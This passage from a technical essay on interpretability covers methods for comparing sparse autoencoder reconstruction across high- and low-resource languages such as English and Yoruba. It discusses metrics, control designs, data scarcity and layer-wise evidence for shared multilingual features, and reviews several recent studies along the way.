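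The number of tokens cancels out of loss recovered and FVE if researchers sum the numerator and the denominator over all tokens before dividing, but not if they score each sentence and average the scores. For example, if a 10-token sentence has 40% of its variance unexplained, a 90-token sentence has 10% unexplained, and both have the same variance per token, summing first gives 13% unexplained, while averaging the two sentences gives 25%. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which measures how tokenizers split African languages, recommends summing first because ratios from short sentences are unstable.

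Longer token sequences may also be harder to reconstruct. *Gemma Scope* reports that in Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero on the first few tokens and grew with position before leveling off. A translation with 50 tokens has more late positions than an English sentence with 20, so it could have a higher average error even if the dictionary suited both languages equally well. Comparing tokens at matching positions, or placing the sentences inside longer passages, would reduce this effect.

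### What to report

No single number is enough to compare languages. For each language and layer, researchers should report:

- the original, deletion and reconstruction losses in nats per token, and the increase per sentence on parallel text
- FVE around the language's own mean, added up over all tokens, without special tokens or the first position, and without any direction that still dominates the variance
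- the average number of active features per token and of tokens per sentence
- a confidence interval from resampling the sentences, as *The African Language Tax* does for its token counts.

Loss recovered is more reliable for comparing two SAEs on the same language than for comparing one SAE across languages. An English-trained SAE and a Yoruba-trained SAE tested on the same Yoruba text at the same layer have the same original and deletion losses, so any difference in their scores comes from their reconstructions.

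## Training on one language and testing on another

If an English-trained SAE scores 0.86 on Yoruba, that could mean the model uses some directions for Yoruba that it doesn't use for English, or that no SAE of that size would score higher. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a Yoruba-trained SAE for comparison.

### The procedure

The full experiment needs three languages: a high-resource language H, a low-resource language L, and another small language U that is unrelated to both. English, Yoruba and Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, would be a reasonable choice. The steps are:

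1. At each layer of the model, train one SAE on H, one on L, one on U, and one on an equal mixture of all three.
2. Give every SAE the same number of training tokens, the same width and the same sparsity, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
3. Score every SAE on parallel text in all three languages, using sentences that are in none of the training sets.

This gives 12 scores per layer for each seed.

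The SAE trained on U is a control that shows how well L can be reconstructed by a dictionary from a language that is very unlikely to be the source of L's features. For a fair comparison, U should resemble L in its share of the model's training text, its script, and how finely the tokenizer splits it. Yoruba and Malagasy both use the Latin alphabet but belong to different language families. Farseen Shaikh's *Inside Tiny Aya*, which describes SAEs for Tiny Aya, a Cohere Labs model built for more than 70 languages, reports that they also activate a similar number of features per token, about 218 each.

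For the same SAEs, equal sparsity in training did not guarantee equal sparsity in testing. Shaikh and colleagues trained them with an average of 64 active features per token, then switched to fixed thresholds for new text. The average rose to about 140 overall, but was 90 in Gujarati, 143 in English and 645 in Irish.

An SAE starts from random values, so its results depend partly on the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features. Reconstruction scores should vary less, because later work cited in the same paper found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction. A small difference in scores between two languages is still hard to interpret without an estimate of how much scores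 vary across seeds.

The mixture SAE provides a separate test of whether the languages share directions. If the three languages used entirely different directions, the SAE would have to divide its features among them and would do about as well on Yoruba as a Yoruba-only SAE with a third of the width and a third of the training text. A clearly better score would be evidence of sharing. However, languages with longer activation vectors count for more in the squared error when training on a mixture. *ChronoLens* (2026), which describes a joint dictionary for matched text in five languages, notes this problem and uses normalization to avoid it.

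### Relative reconstruction

An SAE's own-language score is its reconstruction quality on the language it was trained on, and its cross-language score is its quality on another. Relative reconstruction is the ratio of two scores on the same test language. Writing $S_{A \to B}$ for the score on language B of an SAE trained on A,

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{S_{A \to B}}{S_{B \to B}}$$

A value of 1 means the dictionary from A reconstructs B as well as B's own dictionary does. Both scores come from the same sentences, which avoids most of the problems of comparing scores across languages. Ognev and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to compare language models. They divide their shared dictionary's score on each model by the score of an SAE trained only for that model, and call this the "share of ceiling".

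An experiment on speech shows why the own-language score is needed. *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (2026) trained speech encoders, networks that turn audio into vectors, on English, French or Mandarin and tested each on all three languages, with ten seeds. In the first layer, scores fell by an average of 0.051 on Mandarin and 0.015 on English. But Mandarin scores fell by 0.047 even for encoders trained on Mandarin, and matching the training language to the test language gave an advantage of only 0.022. Without the Mandarin-trained encoders, readers could easily have attributed the whole drop to the language mismatch.

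### A worked example

The following scores are invented. They are fractions of variance explained on Yoruba test sentences at three depths.

| Training language | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba (L) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| English (H) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Malagasy (U) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| *Relative reconstruction, English* | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| *Relative reconstruction, Malagasy* | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

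The English row looks like good evidence of borrowing. In the middle layer, an SAE trained without any Yoruba reconstructs Yoruba 96% as well as one trained on Yoruba. The Yoruba-trained SAE scores the same in the early and middle layers, so the middle layer isn't simply easier to reconstruct.

The Malagasy row weakens this argument. Malagasy is not a plausible source for Yoruba's features, yet its dictionary also does far better in the middle layer and reaches 89%, so most of the peak isn't specific to English. The middle layer might contain features that serve all languages, or any dictionary might do well there for some other reason.

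English still has an advantage, which the ratio understates. On Yoruba text, the middle-layer Yoruba dictionary leaves 0.10 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.14 for the English dictionary and 0.20 for the Malagasy one. The English and Malagasy errors are therefore 1.4 and 2 times the Yoruba dictionary's. In the early layer they are almost equal, at 4.0 and 4.2 times.

Variation between seeds could account for some of these gaps. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds and each figure averages three seeds, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 0.016. The middle-layer gap of 0.06 is then nearly four standard errors, while the early-layer gap of 0.02 is only slightly more than one.

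The Malagasy SAE's good score on Yoruba also doesn't rule out English as the source of the shared features, because the model may reuse English features for Malagasy too. If the model formed a feature for floods from English text and reused it for Malagasy and Yoruba, Malagasy news about floods would activate that feature. An SAE trained on Malagasy would then learn the feature's direction, which would help it reconstruct Yoruba sentences about floods even though it was trained on no English text.

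The table could look the same if the model had instead formed the flood feature from all its languages together. The Malagasy control tests whether the overlap is specific to English and Yoruba, but it cannot show where the overlapping features came from.

### The reverse test

The Yoruba-trained SAE can also be scored on English. If, in the same hypothetical middle layer, the English-trained SAE scores 0.88 on English and the Yoruba-trained SAE scores 0.70, relative reconstruction from Yoruba to English is 0.70/0.88, or about 0.80. This is well below the 0.96 from English to Yoruba.

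Borrowing would explain this asymmetry. If the model processes Yoruba using some of the features it learned from English, a dictionary trained on English should contain most of the features needed for Yoruba text, while one trained on Yoruba should lack many of those needed for English text.

But differences in how varied the text is can produce the same pattern within a single language. An SAE trained on general English text would probably reconstruct recipes fairly well, whereas one trained only on recipes would do badly on general text. This asymmetry is not evidence of which kind of text the model learned from first. English corpora usually cover many more topics and styles than Yoruba ones, which gives an SAE trained on English an advantage when each SAE is tested on the other language.

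Parallel test sentences provide a partial check. If the Yoruba training text lacked the topics in the test, the Yoruba-trained SAE should do badly on those sentences in both languages. A more direct check is to train another English SAE on a narrower corpus, such as the English versions of Wikipedia articles that also exist in Yoruba. If this SAE scored 0.74 on the English test, the Yoruba-trained SAE would reach 95% of its score, and the asymmetry would almost disappear. If it scored 0.87, the variety of the text would explain very little of the asymmetry. Even then, the model might represent English sentences in more detail than Yoruba ones without reusing any English features for Yoruba.

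### Too little text

The Yoruba-trained SAE is the hardest part of the design to build because SAEs usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens. A standard run in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses about 410 million, and Harrasse and colleagues used about 200 million for their transcoders. The 41,548 Yoruba articles in the Infini-News index would come to about 40 million tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, plan to use 5 MB to 1 GB of text per language, which is 1.25 million to 250 million tokens at four bytes per token.

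A shortage of text lowers the own-language score, which raises relative reconstruction. If the Yoruba-trained SAE scored 0.82 instead of 0.90 because its corpus was small, the English-trained SAE's 0.86 would give a ratio of 1.05. A ratio above 1 is a sign that the Yoruba SAE is undertrained. Undertraining could also produce a ratio of 0.98, which would look like strong evidence of feature reuse.

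To measure the effect of a smaller corpus, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.979 with 5 million tokens, 0.985 with 25 million and 0.987 with 500 million. The unrecovered loss was therefore about 60% higher with 5 million tokens than with 500 million (0.021 against 0.013).

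The features differed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the 500-million-token SAE and counted a match only if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions (1 means the same direction). The SAE trained on 5 million tokens matched on 2% of features, and the one trained on 50 million matched on 29%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from using different random seeds, since two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would not match perfectly either. Still, an SAE trained on a few million tokens provides much better evidence about reconstruction than about any particular feature.

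These results are probably too optimistic for Yoruba. Each small training set was a random sample from the 500-million-token stream, so it was about as varied as the whole. A 5-million-token Yoruba corpus might come mostly from a few news sites and religious texts. The same experiments suggest that an unrepresentative sample can do as much harm as a small one. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations far apart from one another, 50 million tokens gave a loss recovered of 0.979, the same as 5 million random ones. This is partly because the resulting SAE activated fewer features per token (58 against 80).

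#### Repetition

Repeating a small corpus gives the SAE more training steps but no new examples. A feature active on one token in 100,000 has 5,000 examples in 500 million tokens and 50 in 5 million. A hundred passes through the smaller corpus would provide 5,000 updates, but from the same 50 examples. The SAE could then fit details of those examples that don't recur in other Yoruba text. Comparing its scores on training and held-out sentences would show whether it had.

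*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* is an extreme case of training on little text. Its SAEs had 114,688 features but 300,000–420,000 training tokens per language, or about three tokens per feature. The reported number and size of the batches imply that training went through the text about four times. The SAEs' high explained variance is weak evidence that so little text is enough, because one dominant direction could account for it.

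For a fair comparison, the English text must be repeated as much as the low-resource text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a simple procedure for language models that would also work for SAEs. The researchers shuffle the text once, keep a fixed number of unique tokens, and repeat those for a set number of passes, in a new order each time.

#### Dead features

Two SAEs of equal width can have different numbers of working features because some features are dead. If 40% of a Yoruba SAE's 16,384 features are dead and only 5% of an equally wide English SAE's are, the Yoruba SAE has about 9,800 working features and the English SAE has about 15,600. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that 10–50% of features can be dead in a poorly tuned SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, and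 nearly zero with a method that constrains the SAE's weights during training.

The survey lists three causes of dead features: starting values in regions with few activations, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and common patterns that leave nothing useful for the remaining features to represent. Researchers can increase the penalty gradually or restart dead features from examples that the SAE reconstructs badly, but neither remedy adds text. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), sparser SAEs needed much more data to revive their dead features. In some SAEs, the share of working features never reached 90%, and the researchers had chosen not to reuse any data.

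The definition of a dead feature also has to suit the corpus. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature in its TopK SAEs as dead after 256,000 examples without activation, while Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would usually be dead by the first definition and alive by the second. With a 5-million-token corpus, no feature can count as dead by the second definition until after two full passes.

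#### Cutting English down to size

The best way to account for unequal corpora is to train another English SAE on only as much text as Yoruba has, with the same number of passes. Comparing it with the full English SAE on English test sentences shows how much the smaller corpus lowers the score. If the score falls from 0.88 to 0.83, Yoruba's own-language score is probably too low by a similar amount or more.

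The small English SAE, trained on as much text as the Malagasy SAE, shows whether English is a better source of directions for Yoruba than Malagasy is. The full English SAE shows how much of Yoruba an ordinary English dictionary covers. If only the full one outperforms the Malagasy SAE, the English advantage in the worked example comes from the amount of text.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have run the full design as of December 2026. Brinkmann and colleagues tested one SAE, trained mostly on English, on nine languages but did not compare it with SAEs trained on each language. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* uses separate SAEs for English and Chinese but reports results for each only on its own language. Zhou and Salhan plan to train one SAE per language and layer, but on separate monolingual models. Song and colleagues used ready-made SAEs.

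Shaikh and his teammates came close to this kind of test by accident, because the training text for their SAEs did not include Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu. They write that the SAEs therefore cannot represent these languages, but they report explained variance only for each SAE as a whole, not for each language. Scoring these SAEs on Zulu text would show whether the claim holds for Zulu.

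### English-only and multilingual SAEs compared

The closest matched comparison is *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), by Al Ghussin and colleagues. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one set using English Wikipedia and the other using equal parts of Wikipedia in 21 languages, including Tibetan and Maltese. Each corpus had 2.1 billion tokens, but training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, so each SAE trained on only about 123 million. An even mixture would give the multilingual SAEs about 5.9 million tokens per language.

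Al Ghussin and colleagues wanted to control which language a model writes in. For each language, they averaged the feature strengths over its text and subtracted the average over the other 20 languages. Adding this difference to the feature strengths while the model runs pushes its output toward that language.

#### Choosing a layer

To predict which layers would work best, they computed a similar difference vector for each language from the activations and measured how strongly each pair of vectors correlated. Their score is

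$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_{k} \lambda_k}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the 21-by-21 table of correlations. It is the share of the variation among the vectors that lies along a single axis. They call $f$ multilinguality and $1 - f$ separability, and choose layers where both are about 0.5. This selects layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama.

A high $f$ does not necessarily mean that languages share directions. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the others, so the vectors cannot all point the same way. With two languages, they would be exact opposites, and $f$ would be 1. With 21 languages, a high value could mean that one contrast dominates the layer, such as that between European and Asian languages.

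#### Steering results

In the main test, the model received a prompt in one language to translate an English sentence, and the intervention pushed the output toward a different language. The table shows averages over all such pairs of languages. Each cell lists the result for the multilingual SAE first, then the result for the English-only SAE. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET is a learned measure of translation quality.

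| Model and layer | Output in the intended language (%) | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | 54.4 / 52.2 | 24.8 / 24.9 | 73.6 / 73.2 |
| Gemma, 23 | 24.3 / 21.7 | 19.7 / 18.9 | 58.2 / 55.3 |
| Gemma, 32 | 17.1 / 13.2 | 15.9 / 15.8 | 47.4 / 46.7 |
| Llama, 6 | 54.2 / 68.8 | 4.4 / 3.4 | 39.8 / 36.6 |
| Llama, 13 | 58.2 / 62.1 | 16.1 / 12.2 | 66.3 / 60.4 |
| Llama, 15 | 57.0 / 60.9 | 22.5 / 21.0 | 73.3 / 71.6 |
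| Llama, 19 | 24.1 / 21.3 | 23.4 / 22.4 | 68.7 / 62.8 |
| Llama, 25 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 3.8 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 31.9 |

Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that multilingual SAEs consistently do better than English-only ones in both models, but their results support this more clearly for Gemma than for Llama. In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs mostly did better, though the differences at the best layer are very small. In Llama, they gave better translations at layers 6 to 19, but the English-only SAEs produced the intended language more often at layers 6, 13 and 15. The results for summarizing articles are also mixed. At layer 15 of Llama, the English-only SAE produced the intended language 44.5% of the time and the multilingual one 30.5%, but at layer 13 the rates were 59.3% and 66.3%. The tables don't show variation between seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

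The layer rule did fairly well. It selected the layers with the highest COMET scores, layer 14 in Gemma and layer 15 in Llama. However, the tables cover only five layers per model, and the other layer it selected in Gemma, layer 23, did much worse than layer 14.

#### Why steering doesn't measure reconstruction

The study reports steering results, not reconstruction quality by language, and one cannot stand in for the other. After changing the feature strengths, Al Ghussin and colleagues add the SAE's original error back to the activation. Because the decoder is linear, the total change to the activation is

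$$\alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\left(\bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{others}}\right) = \alpha\left(\bar{\hat{x}}_{\text{target}} - \bar{\hat{x}}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention and the bars are averages over text. The change depends only on the average reconstruction in each language. An SAE that returned the Tibetan mean for every Tibetan token would explain none of the variance around that mean, yet it could steer toward Tibetan as well as a perfect SAE. The small gap between the English-only and multilingual SAEs therefore doesn't show that English dictionaries reconstruct the other 20 languages well.

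Al Ghussin and colleagues released all their SAEs, so other researchers could score both sets on parallel sentences in the 21 languages without training new ones. This would fill in the English and mixture rows of the design for languages such as Tibetan and Maltese, but the own-language and control SAEs would still have to be trained. Each SAE in the study took about three hours to train on one GPU, so training four SAEs at each of five layers with three seeds would take about 180 GPU hours. For most low-resource languages, finding enough text would be harder than paying for the computing.

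## What differences between layers show

Researchers often divide the layers of a multilingual model into three stages. Early layers turn tokens in the input language into a representation of their meaning. Middle layers process that meaning in a form largely common to all languages, and late layers turn the result back into words of a particular language. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) attributes this account to a 2024 framework by Zhao and colleagues. If the account is right, an SAE trained on English should reconstruct Yoruba badly in the early layers, well in the middle layers, and badly again in the late layers.

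### The predicted curves

A simple model leads to this prediction. Suppose a share $s$ of the variance around the Yoruba mean at some layer lies along directions that English text also uses, and the rest lies along directions that only Yoruba uses. Suppose also that the English-trained SAE reconstructs the first part as well as the Yoruba-trained SAE does but misses the second completely. If the Yoruba-trained SAE reconstructs both parts equally well, relative reconstruction from English to Yoruba equals $s$.

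In the first layer, the activation for the Yoruba word *omi* (water) depends mostly on which token it is, and English text rarely contains that token, so $s$ is small. In the middle layers, the model may represent the word with features for liquids or drinking, which English text also activates, which would raise $s$. Near the end, the activation has to make the next Yoruba token more likely than its English equivalent, so $s$ falls again. $s$ shouldn't reach zero at either end, because Yoruba text also contains digits, punctuation and English names.

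If the model pivots through English, the curve should look almost the same, because an English dictionary would contain the English-specific features that the middle layers use for *omi*. A Malagasy dictionary would also do well in those layers, because Malagasy text would pass through the same English-like form. If the model uses separate machinery for each language, the curve should be low throughout. It might be highest at the start, where identical tokens have identical vectors and the model has not yet mixed in context from the surrounding language.

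| Account | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concept space | Low | High for English and Malagasy dictionaries | Low |
| English pivot | Low | High for both, perhaps with an English advantage | Low |
| Separate machinery | Low, except on identical tokens | Low | Low |

None of these accounts specifies where the middle layers begin. *Copy First, Translate Later* divides a 24-layer model into layers 0–9, 10–15 and 16–23, partly on the basis of the logit lens. In the 80-layer Llama 2, English words led from layer 41 to layer 70. When Qian and Scherrer patched activations in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, content began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice among languages other than English came at about layer 24. Researchers who choose the boundaries after seeing a curve can make many curve shapes fit an account, so it is better to set the boundaries in advance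 with a different method.

The curve may also depend on the model's depth and its tokenizer. Harrasse and colleagues found that features became more multilingual and then less so in their 12-layer models and in Llama 3.2 1B. In a 4-layer model trained on very simple stories, all layers were about equally multilingual. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to combine before representing the words' meaning. Tokenizers also split words in many low-resource languages into small fragments, so a Yoruba curve may rise later than a French one. A comparison at one early layer would then understate how much Yoruba shares with English in later layers.

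### Where language-specific features appear

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B for features tied to one language. They used public SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, of which 32 are active at a time, and ran 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages through the model. For each feature, they computed the fraction of tokens that activated it in each language, scaled the 15 fractions to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

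$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p'_k \ln p'_k$$

A feature active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 15 has an entropy of 2.71. The SAE-LAPE method also requires a feature to be active, in at least one language, on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples. The feature counts as specific to that language only if it is less than half as active in each of the other languages.

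This left 540 features out of about two million, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages followed a similar pattern, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues think this supports the three-stage account, and they saw similar trends for language-specific features in two Gemma 2 models.

The late layers fit the account well. The account also predicts many language-specific features near the input, but the early layers do not show them. The activity thresholds may explain why. "The" makes up roughly one word in 20 of English text, so a feature for that word alone would fail the 10% test, and features for rarer words would fall even further short. The early layers could contain thousands of language-specific features that the method excludes. Harrasse and colleagues set no such minimum but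 weighted each feature by how often it was active, and they found that the early layers were relatively language-specific, including in Llama 3.2 1B.

SAEs probably didn't cause the difference, since Andrylie and colleagues found a similar distribution in individual neurons. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue used a different statistic on larger models, including Llama 3 8B, and found that the neurons whose activity correlated most with one language were mainly in the first and last layers.

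The rule about other languages is also lenient. A feature active on 20% of Japanese tokens and on 9% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would count as specific to Japanese, although Japanese contributes only 14% of the sum of the 15 rates. One of the Japanese features that Andrylie and colleagues found was also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

Feature counts are a poor guide to reconstruction, because a few features active on most Yoruba tokens could account for more of the variance than thousands of rare ones. These SAEs also reconstruct only what each layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, and that part processes each token separately. All 15 languages have far more text on the web than Yoruba does.

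### How many directions each language uses

Tezuka and Inoue measured how many directions each language occupies at every layer of Llama 3 8B and two other 32-layer models. They took 1,000 questions in each of English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean and collected the activation at the last token of each question. They then found the smallest number of directions, $k$, that accounts for 95% of the total squared length:

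$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2} \geq 0.95$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the activation matrix, from largest to smallest. Each squared value is the activations' total squared length along one direction, and $r$ is the number of nonzero values. The first and last layers needed relatively few directions, particularly in Japanese and Korean, and the middle layers needed more.

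The low counts at both ends may be partly artificial. The formula does not subtract the mean, so a large mean activation inflates the share of the first direction. If the mean accounts for 90% of the squared length, one direction covers that 90%, and the others only have to cover half of the remaining 10%. Activations in early layers also depend mostly on the token, and questions in Japanese and Korean often end in the same few particles or verb endings, so many of the 1,000 activations could be nearly identical.

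Each language could use its own directions in the middle layers, so a higher count there doesn't show that languages share them. Tezuka and Inoue provide better evidence of sharing by comparing nearest neighbors. For each English sentence, they found the five others with the most similar activations, and did the same for its translation. The two sets of neighbors overlapped most in the middle layers, so the activations for the same sentences had a similar arrangement in both languages there. This is still weaker evidence than good reconstruction, because two languages could have the same arrangement along different directions. In plots of the activations, Dutch and Italian stayed close to English in all layers, whereas Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with it even in the middle layers. This suggests that cross-language scores will have a lower peak for languages distant from English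 than for those close to it.

Researchers could use the same calculation to test for shared directions with little compute. They could take the strongest English directions at each layer and compute how much of the Yoruba variance they cover. A few thousand sentences might be enough. The test would miss differences in how the two languages combine directions within the same space, but an SAE might detect them.

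Tezuka and Inoue also looked for "transfer neurons", which move activations into the shared region. In layers 1 to 20, they scored each neuron by how far its output moved activations toward a midpoint between English and the other language. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, 0.2% of the total, to zero. Afterward, the similarity of two sentences' activations was a much weaker sign of whether the sentences were translations of each other or unrelated.

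The intervention also harmed answers to factual questions. Tezuka and Inoue scored each answer by how well its words matched those of the reference answer, and looked at questions on which Llama 3 8B originally scored above 0.5:

| Language | Original score | Change without transfer neurons | Change without 1,000 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
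| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

They conclude that transfer neurons are critical for reasoning. However, Dutch and Italian lost the most, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Both are already close to English in the first layers, so they should depend on these neurons least. The neurons may also do something else the model depends on, possibly in English too. Repeating the test on English questions would help show whether they do.

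### Language identity at every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) challenge the idea that the middle layers are independent of language. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over the tokens of each sentence and trained a classifier to recognize about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. Its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.91 at layer 1 and 0.88 at layers 8 and 16. They also compared translations of the same parliamentary sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At all three layers, 98–99% of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

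These results are compatible with a high cross-language score in the middle layers. A model could represent Yoruba content along the same directions as English content and also add a constant vector to every Yoruba activation, which would make the language easy to recognize. Averaging over tokens makes such a constant stand out because differences between tokens partly cancel. If those differences were independent, averaging over 25 tokens would reduce them to a fifth of their size and leave the constant unchanged. The layer measure in *Multilingual Steering by Design* also compares only language averages, so it can't detect whether the content is shared.

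An SAE trained on English could be scored on Yoruba text with and without the constant part of its reconstruction error. Comparing the two scores would show whether the languages differ at layer 8 mainly by a constant or also in how the layer represents content.

### Weaker activations in lower-resource languages

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how strongly the same features respond to different languages across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected English phrases that activated it to more than 80% of its maximum. They kept up to three tokens on either side of the most active one and used machine translation to produce versions in nine other languages. They then compared average feature strengths in a high-resource group (Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian) and a medium-to-low-resource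 group (Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam):

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}}$$

The gap was largest at layer 6 (26.3%) and was still 19.9% at layer 25. Sin and colleagues suggest that deeper layers rely more on shared representations. But the gap is a poor test of the three-stage account because it compares two groups of non-English languages. A late feature active only on English would be inactive in both groups, so it would not affect the gap.

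Translation quality is another possible cause. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may affect the lower-resource languages most, and a fragment of about seven tokens gives a translation system little context. A bad Malayalam translation could lower a feature's strength even if the model handled good Malayalam perfectly.

They also computed the cosine similarity between the activations of English phrases and their translations. The similarity was lowest in the first and last layers and above 0.7 in most of the layers between, which looks like the predicted curve. But if all activations share a large component, even unrelated phrases will have high similarity. Tezuka and Inoue avoided this problem by comparing translations with unrelated sentences.

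On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 53.7% in English but about 26% in Marathi and Malayalam, which is close to chance. Sin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to bring its activations in other languages closer to those in English. Malayalam activations at layer 20 rose by 88%, but accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Weak activations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

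### How to read a layer curve

A raw cross-language curve also depends on how hard each layer is to reconstruct in any language. Suppose an English-trained SAE scores 0.56, 0.72 and 0.56 on Yoruba in an early, a middle and a late layer. The middle-layer peak fits the three-stage account. But if a Yoruba-trained SAE scores 0.70, 0.90 and 0.70 on the same layers, relative reconstruction (the first score divided by the second) is 0.80 at every layer, with no peak.

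Raw scores can also hide a peak in the middle layers. Tezuka and Inoue's results suggest that these layers use more directions, which could make them harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of features. For example, cross-language scores of 0.60, 0.67 and 0.60 for early, middle and late layers look almost flat. But if the own-language scores are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.90, dividing by them gives relative reconstruction of 0.67, 0.96 and 0.67.

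Activations also grow longer with depth, a pattern that *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes as systemic. Over the layers it analyzes, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Qwen3-8B-Base, an SAE with the same fidelity throughout would have about 19 times as much squared error at the end of that range as at the start. Fidelity and FVE correct for this growth, but raw errors and feature strengths do not. Loss recovered is hard to compare between layers for a different reason. An error at layer 5 passes through more of the model than one at layer 30, and the layers in between may amplify or correct it.

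A feature written to the residual stream at layer 8 may still be present at layer 20, which makes it harder to tell where the model computes it. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites work by Balagansky and colleagues in which most features changed relatively little across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports much more turnover, with over half of features appearing or disappearing at each layer and 80% in the later ones. Its strict criterion may explain some of the difference, since it counted two features as the same only if their correlation was at least 0.95.

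Layers have enough in common for one SAE to reconstruct activations from all of them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), an SAE trained on activations from every layer had about the same reconstruction error as SAEs trained on single layers. A smooth peak over 20 layers may therefore be much weaker evidence than 20 independent measurements would be.

Good reconstruction at a layer is also weak evidence that the layer computes anything shared. Suppose 80% of the Yoruba variance at layer 15 comes from content already present at layer 8, and the English dictionary reconstructs that part as well as the Yoruba dictionary does. Suppose it reconstructs the other 20%, which layers 9 to 15 added, only half as well. If the two parts are uncorrelated, relative reconstruction is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$. The score would be high even though English and Yoruba share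 much less of what layers 9 to 15 computed.

One way to check is to train SAEs on what each layer adds to the residual stream, as well as on the stream itself. If relative reconstruction peaks in the middle layers for both, those layers write along shared directions. If it peaks only for the residual stream, the middle layers may mostly be carrying forward what earlier layers wrote. Another check, which takes less compute, is to apply the English dictionary from layer 8 to Yoruba activations at layer 15, after adjusting for their larger norm. If it reconstructs them nearly as well as the dictionary trained at layer 15, most of the shared directions were probably already in use at layer 8.

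## Other explanations for good or bad reconstruction

The argument from a high cross-language score to feature reuse has three steps:

1. An SAE trained on English reconstructs the model's Yoruba activations well.
2. It could do so only if the model builds those activations from features that it also uses for English.
3. The model therefore relies on English features when it processes Yoruba.

Step 1 is a measurement, while step 3 also needs interventions, because a model can represent something without using it. Step 2 is the weakest part. An English dictionary can reconstruct Yoruba well for several reasons that have little to do with shared features, and it can reconstruct Yoruba badly even when the model does share features between the languages.

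### A wide dictionary

An SAE with tens of thousands of directions can approximate many vectors unrelated to its training text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They fixed the directions of some SAEs at random and trained only how each SAE chose among them. With 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token, these SAEs explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE.

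Another version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, and it explained 79%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that random directions can reconstruct well, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to fit the data.

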